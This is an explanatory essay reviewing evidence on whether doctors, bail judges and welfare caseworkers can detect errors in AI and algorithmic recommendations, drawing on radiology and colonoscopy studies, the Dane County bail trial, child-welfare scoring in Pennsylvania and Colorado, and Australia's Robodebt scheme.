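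Doctors who notice that advice is poor don't always reach a better answer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors rated a model's biased responses lower, but their own answers mostly stayed the same or got worse after they read those responses. Showing them the model's reasoning did not help. The estimates are too imprecise to say how large the effect was, but the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues behaved similarly.

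### Patients on their own

A patient who asks a chatbot about a symptom has less to check the answer against than a doctor does. The laypeople in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues caught many of an AI's medical errors, but they could search the web, and the researchers had written the questions. Patients with a real complaint have to decide what to mention, and may not know which details matter. The same model could do well on a doctor's full notes and badly on a patient's two-line message. Neither the trials with doctors nor the experiments with prepared questions measures how often this happens.

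Patients also learn little from experience about when to trust an AI diagnosis. Most coughs and headaches clear up whatever anyone does, so bad advice to stay at home usually seems right afterwards. Each person also has few serious illnesses to learn from.

Patients have some information that a doctor or a model may lack, such as when the pain started and whether they take the tablets listed in their record. This means they can catch an error based on false information about them. But knowing their own symptoms doesn't make it much easier for them to judge whether a diagnosis follows from accurate information.

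### Measuring the outcome instead

A hospital can find out whether AI benefits patients without knowing whether its doctors trust it correctly. The Swedish screening trial by Gommers and colleagues compared the whole screening process with and without AI, so its results already include the effects of any misplaced trust. Radiologists caught a larger share of cancers with AI and raised no more false alarms. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier results from the same trial, in which AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%. Not all of those extra detections benefit patients, since some cancers that screening finds would never have made the woman ill.

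ecancer presented the latest results as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. In groups of about 53,000 women, that is roughly 82 interval cancers with AI against 93 without, a small enough difference to be chance. Women in the AI group were also less likely to have an aggressive or advanced cancer diagnosed in the two years after screening.

The trial doesn't show that radiologists could tell when the AI was wrong. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, so it may have helped largely by directing attention to the right scans. That would fit Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that AI can be more useful for dividing up the work than for advising on each case.

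### Two years with the same tool

Doctors who use a tool every day may come to trust it more, with or without good reason. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as one hospital system introduced an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged when the tool was new, but 12% by the second year.

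Agreement rates alone can't show whether radiologists have learned that the tool is reliable or have stopped checking its flags. If 20 of every 100 flags are false alarms, radiologists who reject only 12 must be accepting at least 8 false ones. If only 10 are false alarms, rejecting 12 could be close to perfect.

Patient mortality did not change, while the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI improved the workflow without harming patients. The stable mortality suggests there were no large harms, but a modest rise in missed clots or needless treatment might not affect mortality enough to detect.

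Individual radiologists also differed widely, with some rejecting half of the clots that the AI flagged and others accepting nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, at least one group must have trusted the AI too much or too little.

### When the AI is switched off

Long use of AI could also weaken the skill a doctor needs to check it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study of this by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help spot adenomas.

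Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before exposure to AI and 22.4% after, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after exposure. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

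The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, and that the heavier workload could explain the fall. The fall was also larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates, as would be expected if those centres' early figures were partly due to luck.

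Deskilling is a plausible but not established explanation of the Polish results. A randomised trial that took AI away from some doctors after months of use would provide much stronger evidence. Deskilling would matter most where hospitals rely on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes, because a doctor who finds fewer adenomas unaided is also less able to notice the ones an AI misses.

### Does experience help doctors catch errors?

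In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each. Its first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

A radiologist who gave the right grade despite a wrong suggestion must have rejected the suggestion. The results therefore give a maximum for how often each group followed wrong suggestions and a minimum for how often it detected them.

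| Radiologists | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed wrong suggestions, at most | Error detection, at least (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80.2% | −0.5 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.2% | 6.1 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 27.8 |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. Nearly all the advantage of experience appeared when the suggestion was wrong, but even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade to more than half of those mammograms. At these rates, they would have been right on about 71% of the last 40 mammograms, compared with 70% for copying the AI every time.

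*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the AI was simulated, so the figures don't transfer directly to hospitals. Users might also stop trusting a real system that made so many errors. The figures compare working with right and wrong suggestions, not working with and without AI, so the experienced radiologists may have resisted wrong suggestions simply because they would have graded more of the mammograms correctly on their own.

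*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* comes closer to separating these explanations, because its nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. An aneurysm is a bulge in a blood vessel, and the AI wrongly marked one in some of the scans. Without AI, readers at every level of experience rated 60% to 63% of these scans as unremarkable. With AI, the figure fell to 23% for inexperienced readers and 47% for moderately experienced ones, but stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Since all three groups gave similar ratings without AI, experience seems here to have protected readers from the AI's influence. The result needs repeating, because each group had only 30 readings.

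A doctor can examine what an AI flags in a false alarm, but nothing draws her attention to the mistake when it wrongly clears a scan. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which the median share of cancers that radiologists caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed them. The radiologists also spent less time looking at the cancers. How well doctors resist false alarms may therefore be a poor guide to how well they catch the cases an AI misses, which are usually worse for the patient.

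Expert doctors are more accurate to begin with, and their expertise probably also helps them catch AI errors. The evidence for this is strongest for false alarms, and experts still miss many of them. Expertise also doesn't guarantee that a doctor will benefit from AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists benefited. Radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

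## Do judges improve on risk scores when they overrule them?

A judge who rejects a risk score's advice to release a defendant won't find out whether that was the right decision if the defendant stays in jail, whereas a radiologist who rejects an AI's warning may eventually learn whether she was right. Judges therefore learn little from experience about when to overrule a score, and researchers have had to find indirect ways to measure how well they do it.

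### What the judge sees

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is meant to help judges decide, at the first hearing after an arrest, whether to release the defendant before trial and on what conditions. It uses the defendant's age and criminal record, but not race or sex, to rate the risk that he will miss court and the risk that he will commit a new crime, each on a scale from 1 to 6. It also gives a yes-or-no warning about violent crime.

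A fixed formula combines these scores with local considerations, such as the court's resources, to produce a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges mainly choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return to court. Some defendants pay cash bail and go home rather than stay in jail.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the information a judge receives. Court staff give her a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the record behind them, and she may follow, modify or ignore the advice. She also has a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Sometimes the defence lawyer tells her about the defendant's job, family and how long he has lived in the area. She is legally required to consider such ties to the community, which the PSA leaves out. This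 extra information could help her make better decisions than the formula, or it could give her more reasons to follow a hunch.

### Who gains from bail?

Detention costs the person detained about $30,000 in lost earnings and government benefits alone, according to an estimate cited in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*. Whether anyone benefits depends on what the defendant would have done if released.

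Imai and colleagues call a defendant safe if he would come to court whatever the judge decides, preventable if he would miss court unless she sets high enough bail, and risky if he would miss it either way. Bail makes a difference only in the preventable cases. They estimate that 67% of defendants in Dane County were safe, 13% preventable and 20% risky. These estimates assume that the researchers' records contained everything relevant that the judge knew, which is doubtful because lawyers also gave her information in court. The researchers' other main findings changed little when they relaxed that assumption.

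A defendant who would be safe to release but can't pay his bail is jailed needlessly. Court records can't identify such defendants, because they show what people did on release only for those who were released. This is called the selective labels problem, and because of it nobody can score a judge's decisions one by one.

### One judge in Wisconsin

The Dane County trial avoided part of this problem by randomizing in which cases the judge saw a score. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the number was even. Prosecutors could not influence the numbering, so the assignment was effectively random.

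The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published analyses cover 1,891 people from the first 12 months, each followed for a year. The percentages below come from the counts that Imai and colleagues report.

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail up to $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Cash bail above $1,000 | 11.2% | 11.9% |
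| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Chance could easily have produced each of these differences, but the PSA may still have had an effect. By a simple calculation, it could have raised or lowered the share of signature bonds by as much as about four percentage points, and violent crime could have fallen by as much as one point or risen by as much as three. The share who missed court is also uncertain because a later version of the data puts it at 18% overall instead of 29%.

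The totals were similar, but who had to post bail changed. The next table shows how often the judge imposed cash bail under each recommendation, using counts from Ben-Michael and colleagues' reanalysis of the trial.

| PSA recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |

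Seeing the PSA's recommendation made the judge more lenient when the recommendation was lenient and harsher when it was harsh, and the two shifts cancelled out. Her overall agreement with the PSA rose by 5.6 percentage points, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. She still overrode the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where she saw it, and in 162 of those 232 overrides she was more lenient than it recommended.

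The PSA may have affected the judge's decisions about men and women differently. In the raw counts, the share of women who got a signature bond rose from 79% to 84% when the judge had the PSA, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. Imai and colleagues found hints that the judge became more lenient towards women at every level of risk, and stricter towards men who were likely to commit a violent crime. If so, the PSA helped her distinguish defendants by risk among men but not among women. Imai and colleagues found no clear effect on racial differences. Only 400 of the defendants were women, so these results are tentative.

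### Fewer errors?

Agreeing more with a recommendation is an improvement only if the recommendation is good. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore compared the judge's errors with and without the recommendation, using the method from the earlier invented example. If more of the people who would stay out of trouble get a signature bond, fewer of them face unnecessary bail.

The counts from Imai and colleagues allow a rough version of this calculation. The share of all defendants who got a signature bond and committed no new crime was 52.4% without the PSA and 53.1% with it, so unnecessary bail fell by about 0.7 percentage points. The share who got a signature bond and committed a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, the two kinds of error fell by less than two points, with a margin of error of about seven points either way.

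Ben-Michael and colleagues used updated data and adjusted for differences between defendants, which makes the estimate more reliable. They found no significant change in the judge's errors for any of the three outcomes. They also found no sign that seeing the recommendation helped her override it correctly.

### The score on its own

The PSA did not decide any defendant's case in the trial. The researchers could still work out, within limits, what would have happened if the judge had always followed it. To do this, they sorted the 943 cases in which she did not see the PSA by whether her decision matched its recommendation.

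| Judge | PSA | Cases | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | Same decision, so no difference |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | Same decision, so no difference |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | What the defendant did on a signature bond |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | Not what he would have done on one |

Only the 89 cases in the last row are a problem. We can handle them by calculating the result twice, once under the assumption most favourable to the PSA and once under the least favourable.

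Suppose that 15 of the 195 defendants in the third row committed a violent crime (an invented figure). The judge was wrong about those 15, and the PSA would have been wrong about the other 180. If none of the 89 would have committed a violent crime, the judge was wrong about all of them too, but following the PSA would still have caused 76 more errors (180 − 15 − 89). If all 89 would have committed one, following the PSA would have caused 254 more errors (180 − 15 + 89). The true difference is unknown, but the judge makes fewer errors than the PSA anywhere in that range. Randomization narrows the range a little more, because the judge gave signature bonds to some people in the other group whose counterparts here had to post bail.

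With the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that always following the PSA would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions, especially for non-white defendants. They found no clear difference in false negatives. The PSA also made more errors in total for violent crime.

Much of this comes from the formula's threshold for recommending cash bail. It recommended cash bail in 36% of these cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. Only about 5% of defendants committed a new violent crime, so giving everyone a signature bond would have been right about 95% of the time, more often than either the PSA or the judge. This comparison doesn't show whether the judge would beat a formula that used the same scores but recommended cash bail less often.

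The result also depends on how bad each error is. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge over the PSA if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, they favour her if the crime is no more than about 2.9 times as bad as unnecessary bail. Many people would say that a violent crime is much worse than that, in which case the data are inconclusive. They did not favour the PSA even when unnecessary bail was treated as anywhere from 0.01 to 100 times as bad as the crime.

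Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the cases in which the judge should see the PSA. Their best rule showed it to her only when the scores for missing court and new crime were fairly high and the violence warning was on. This would have cut her error rate by just one percentage point. They also gave the same facts about each defendant to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to decide as a Dane County judge. It too would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the real judge did. Newer models might do better, but they would have no more information about the defendant than the PSA uses.

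All these figures come from about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method rather than as final results.

### What if every case had a score?

The trial also assumes that seeing a score in one case doesn't affect how the judge decides cases without scores. Raji and Liu (2025) doubt this in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. People like to decide consistently, and only one judge took part in Dane County. If she saw the PSA in half of her cases, she might have ignored it to treat everyone alike.

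Raji and Liu describe three ways in which the design of a trial could change how far a judge follows a score:

- **Exposure.** She relies on the score more as she sees it in a larger share of her cases.
- **Capacity.** She can act on only so many high-risk warnings, so she responds less as they become more frequent.
- **Trust.** She responds less after seeing the score make mistakes.

Suppose a judge starts to follow a score only once she has seen it in more than 60% of her cases. A trial that shows it in half of them would find no effect, even though her decisions could change a great deal if the court adopted the score for everyone. A trial of a score with a lower cut-off for "high risk" could also mislead, because it would produce more warnings than she could act on. She can come to trust the score through experience only if she learns what happened to the defendants, which judges often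 don't.

The judge might also learn from the cases with scores and apply what they learned to the cases without scores, as participants in Green and Chen's 2019 bail task seem to have done. Decisions in the two halves of a trial would then look alike because the scores had improved both.

The Dane County judge moved towards the PSA's recommendation when she saw it, so she was not ignoring it altogether. Imai and colleagues also report evidence that whether one case had a score did not affect her decisions in others. But their test might miss a habit that built up over months, and we cannot tell from the trial how she would have behaved with a score in every case. A better trial would include many judges and vary the share of cases in which each of them saw a score. Including many judges would also solve the problem that one judge may not be typical.

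### Ninety percent of judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used court records rather than an experiment to compare many judges in one American city. If cases reach judges more or less at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The lenient judges' records then show how some of the people whom strict judges detained would probably have behaved if released.

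"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining 100 people and a judge decides to release 20 of them. If she has useful information, those 20 should be less likely to offend than the other 80. If they are just as likely to offend, she has reduced the number of people in jail but done no better than if she had picked the 20 at random.

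The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacks and overreact less to striking events. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, radiologists likewise gained more from the patient's clinical history than from the AI.

A ban on overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions by this measure, but it would prevent the best judges from using what they know. A court could instead measure how well each judge's overrides turn out and give more freedom to those who do well. That would require a large number of cases per judge, and judges who knew the court was measuring their overrides might start to override for different reasons.

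Judges have reasons to follow or reject a recommendation besides whether it is right. Some bail judges are elected, and they could lose votes if someone they released commits a crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the increase did little for public safety.

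A recommendation may also protect a judge from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding a recommendation changed decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same. Albright thinks recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, if a defendant commits a crime after release, it may help the judge to say that the official guidance was to release him.

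These studies suggest that the wording and default advice that come with a score can matter as much as its accuracy. They also make the Dane County trial harder to interpret, because it gave the judge the scores and the recommendation on the same printout.

### The same number of people in jail

A fairer comparison of judges and algorithms would hold the number of people detained constant, so that neither could look better just by being harsher or more lenient. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) did this for New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained an algorithm on past cases and estimated that letting it choose whom to jail could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told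 judges to consider.

Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, and they checked their estimates by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. They started with the people whom lenient judges released and had the algorithm pick the riskiest of them to jail, until it had detained as many people as a strict judge would. They then compared crime among those the algorithm left free with crime among the people whom strict judges released. They didn't have to guess what a detained person would have done, because the algorithm only jailed people who had in fact been released and whose behaviour was on record.

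These results conflict less with Dane County than they appear to. Kleinberg and colleagues let the algorithm rank defendants and kept the number of detentions fixed, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues tested finished recommendations, which called for bail far more often than the judge did. A score can rank people well even when the cut-off used to turn it into a recommendation is bad. The two studies also involved different algorithms, and the Wisconsin judge could have been one of the better ones.

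The New York figures are also estimates of what an algorithm might achieve if it decided alone, but courts don't use algorithms that way. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) cites evaluations from several places where judges mostly used their discretion to detain people the tool would have released, and detention rates stayed much higher than expected. The Dane County judge tended to override in the other direction, which is another reason not to generalise from her.

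### Aims that the score leaves out

Judges who seem to predict badly may be aiming at something other than prediction. A judge might release a father, despite a fairly high risk that he will miss court, because his children would otherwise go into care. If he then misses court, the measures above count her decision as a mistake, even though she may have predicted the risk perfectly and made the right decision by her own standards.

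This objection has less force for bail than for sentencing. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* points out that a sentencing judge has to balance retribution against mercy, while a bail judge has a narrower task. It also describes bail judges as mostly untrained, and as deciding on the spot with limited information and little or no contact with the defendant, conditions that make honest mistakes likely.

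Kleinberg and colleagues also checked whether some other aims could explain why judges did worse than the algorithm. They found that an algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, and reduce racial disparities in detention, so concern for public safety or racial equality doesn't explain it. Concern for defendants' families still could, because the data had no information about them.

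Another approach is to look for decisions that no sensible set of priorities could explain. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. That minimum is much lower than the 90% of judges who did worse than the algorithm in Angelova and colleagues' study. The studies differ in place and method, but the gap illustrates that a judge can be less accurate than an algorithm without misjudging risk in a way that researchers can prove.

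### When a score changes what people value

If judges have other aims, a risk score could lead them to neglect those aims, because it puts a number on one consideration and leaves the rest as vague as before. Earlier experiments had found that scores changed decisions. In one, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions, and a score made them more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a well-off one. But the score could have done this just by changing their estimates of risk.

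Green and Chen designed their 2021 experiment to separate the two explanations. They recruited 2,140 laypeople in the United States through Mechanical Turk for tasks involving defendants awaiting trial and applicants for government home improvement loans. They treated each decision as having two stages, in which a person first judges the risk and then weighs it against other things, such as the defendant's liberty or the applicant's need. They compared how likely people were to detain a defendant, or refuse a loan, at the same level of perceived risk with and without an algorithm's estimate.

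In a hypothetical example, people without a score detain 20% of the defendants they consider low-risk and 50% of those they consider high-risk. With a score, they detain 18% and 56%. Their view of who is dangerous may be unchanged, but they now give it more weight when deciding whom to detain.

In the experiment's bail task, the algorithm made people's predictions more accurate, but it also made their decisions more sensitive to increases in perceived risk. Because risk estimates tend to be higher for black defendants, the added sensitivity increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, people became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, and the amount of aid fell by 8.3%.

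Giving more weight to risk in the loan task could have been an improvement if people had previously worried too little about defaults. Green and Chen object that nobody chose this change. A government that adopts a score to make its predictions more accurate could end up with a stricter lending policy that no legislature debated, and a test of the score's accuracy would not reveal it.

The participants were laypeople who faced no consequences, and the effect on bail was small. Green and Chen reply that judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as laypeople, which makes the result plausible for officials but doesn't establish it. The Dane County trial offers a partial check. The judge there imposed cash bail about as often with the PSA as without it, but she became harsher where the PSA recommended bail and more lenient where it didn't. The score may have made risk count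 for more in her decisions, or she may simply have learned something from it about the defendants. The trial did not record how risky she thought they were, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

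## Can caseworkers and agencies tell when a welfare algorithm does harm?

Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did no better than chance when they overrode an algorithm. Staff on a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better, at least when a software fault gave them some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the staff often made the decision that the correct score would have supported.

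### Wrong scores on a hotline

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator to the family. In August 2016 the county began giving its screeners a score from 1 to 20 for most calls. Two models used county records to estimate each child's chances of being placed outside the home and of being reported again. The screener saw the highest score for any child in the call. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

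Some of the software's database queries returned zeros in place of the real values, so a score could miss part of a family's history. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores screeners had seen with scores recalculated from the correct data. Most of the scores screeners saw were correct or close, but some were far off. Creating these errors deliberately for an experiment would have been unethical, because it would have meant giving staff false information about children in danger.

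Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent an investigator to almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and to about 30% of the others. If they had simply followed the displayed score, they would have treated both groups alike. Of the families they met, investigators accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the second.

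Screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the calls that the software had wrongly marked as needing a supervisor's approval to drop, compared with 66% of all calls with that mark. The 66% includes the wrongly marked calls, so the gap between wrongly and correctly marked calls was more than nine percentage points. Screeners therefore detected some of the errors, but they still investigated most of the wrongly marked calls. Below the top range, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparably clear sign that screeners discounted inflated scores.

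Screeners took the tool into account when they got these results. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after they had the tool, but for families whose correct placement score was 18 or more, the rate rose from 58% to 71%. The share of investigations that led to no services fell from 63% to 56%. Because these figures compare two periods, something else could have contributed to the changes.

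The fault distorted facts that the screeners could read correctly elsewhere, because they had the details of the call and could open the county's records. They had also learned the job before there was a score. A screener who starts now, with a score on every call, might check the records less carefully. The study also can't show whether screeners would notice a score that used correct facts but was wrong about the family, because it compares their decisions with the corrected score rather than with what happened to the child.

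Screeners also seem to have made up for individual wrong scores without discovering that the software was faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have found the fault if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, though they might also have trusted those facts and stopped looking at the records. Students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues likewise rejected several of an adviser's wrong answers without concluding that the adviser was bad.

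### Overrides and racial disparities

In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the Allegheny workers' decisions had a smaller racial disparity than the tool's would have had alone. This finding is distinct from workers' ability to correct miscalculated scores, since screeners could do that and still make unfair decisions. The analysis repeats an earlier one with updated data from the county, and the main findings held.

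De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that when the tool was introduced, the rate of investigation fell slightly for black children and rose slightly for white children. The two results are compatible, because theirs compares workers with the tool to workers without it, and the other compares workers with the tool to the tool alone.

But a smaller disparity in investigations doesn't show that the workers' overrides were right. If a screener drops a high-scoring call about a black family, the gap narrows whether or not the child was in danger. To find out whether children were better off, researchers need to know what happened to them afterwards, including those whose families nobody visited.

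### Counting injuries in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested the effects of a child-welfare algorithm in a randomised trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate, and chose about 30% of them. For randomly selected households, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years. The score summarised past records but left out the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children.

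Grimon and Mills then linked the children to statewide hospital records. This largely avoids the selective labels problem, because hospitals record a child's injury whether or not anyone investigated the family. The table shows the six types of hospital visit they counted. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

| Type of visit | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
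|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol related | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six measures fell, but each drop could fairly easily be due to chance. Combined into one index of harm, they fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had preregistered the six measures but not this way of combining them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, with p-values up to 0.10. The measures also overlap, so they aren't independent evidence. For example, one visit can count as both a high-priority admission and an injury. The trial is good evidence that the score helped children, but a second trial would be useful.

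Teams with the score investigated as many families as teams without it and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores, so the benefit did not come from following the score. Notes suggest that teams with the score talked more about things it left out, such as recent changes in a family. Grimon and Mills think the score may have spared teams from having to piece together a family's history, which left them more attention for the new allegation. They also estimate that teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, although they could not legally test this directly.

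Racial disparities in investigations may have fallen as well. Without the score, teams investigated black children with below-average predicted risk far more often than similar children of other races, a gap of 60 percentage points. With the score, the rates were about the same. But the trial included only 170 black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared. An earlier version of the paper also reported a highly statistically significant fall in health disparities between groups, but that result depended on a software error. The corrected estimates still show a fall, but it is no longer statistically significant.

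The workers could not have learned from experience that the score was helping, because it prevented only about three injury admissions for every 100 children and the teams had no routine way to see who ended up in hospital. Even with the records of thousands of children, Grimon and Mills could barely detect an effect of that size. Their index also leaves out the distress of families investigated for no good reason, so it is an incomplete measure of the score's benefit.

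### Averaging in Australia

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used tax records to claim back welfare payments from current and former recipients, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, investigated how the scheme came about and why it lasted so long. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her overview of its findings.

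Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than a risk score. The tax office knew roughly how much a person had earned over a year, and the department divided that total evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight over the year, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. By law, her benefit depends on what she actually earned in each fortnight, so she owes nothing.

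The department had long compared its records with the tax office's, but before Robodebt a mismatch only started an inquiry. Each year, compliance officers examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, the department planned to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, and recipients had to prove that they owed nothing. People could receive a debt based on averaging if they didn't reply, or if they went online and confirmed their annual income total without knowing how the department would use it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those whose cases the online system had handled.

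Many people saw the problem, some before the scheme began. The table is based on the Commission's overview, except for the compliance officer's warnings, which come from Macdonald (2023), *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

| When | Who saw a problem | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services, who advised that averaging might not fit the law | The proposal to Cabinet left out averaging and claimed that the way of assessing income would not change |
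| 2015 | Staff running the pilots, in which only about 40% of people made contact | The department expanded the scheme without a proper evaluation |
| Early 2016 | Compliance officer Colleen Taylor, who told her supervisor that staff were raising debts that did not exist | The scheme went fully online that September and sent 20,000 notices a week |
| December 2016 and January 2017 | Recipients, journalists and welfare organisations | Ministers defended the scheme in public |
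| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigated complaints about government and asked whether averaging was lawful | Officials misled him, and in April he reported that the debts were accurate on the information available |
| Over several years | Tribunal members, who cancelled debts because averaging could not prove them | The department corrected those cases and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm, whose draft advice was that averaging was not permissible | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
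| 2019 | Two recipients who went to the Federal Court, and then the government's own Solicitor-General | In November the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone |

The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. It had expected the package of benefit measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

Nobody knows how accurate the debts were. The refunds covered every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, even when the person had been overpaid to some extent, so they can't be used to count the people who owed nothing. To find out, the department would have had to check people's actual fortnightly earnings, which averaging had allowed it to skip.

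### How harm can look like success

Recipients often knew at once that their debts were wrong. But according to the extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the department's decision-makers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved. By that standard, a wrong debt counted as a success if the recipient paid it or at least didn't contest it.

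Suppose an agency sends out 1,000 debt notices for A$2,000 each, about the size of the average Robodebt refund, and 600 of them are wrong. If 30 of those 600 people appeal and win, the agency will record 970 valid debts worth A$1.94 million and an error rate of 3%. The true error rate is 60%, and people owe only A$800,000. An official who reads the agency's figures carefully and in good faith will conclude that the system works well.

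Robodebt's victims had good reasons not to appeal. The notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt. Some debts went back five years or more, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Letters went to old addresses, so some people first heard of a debt from a debt collector. The department had deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of its first letters, to push people online. The Commission concluded that some people undoubtedly paid money they didn't owe because they couldn't disprove the debt.

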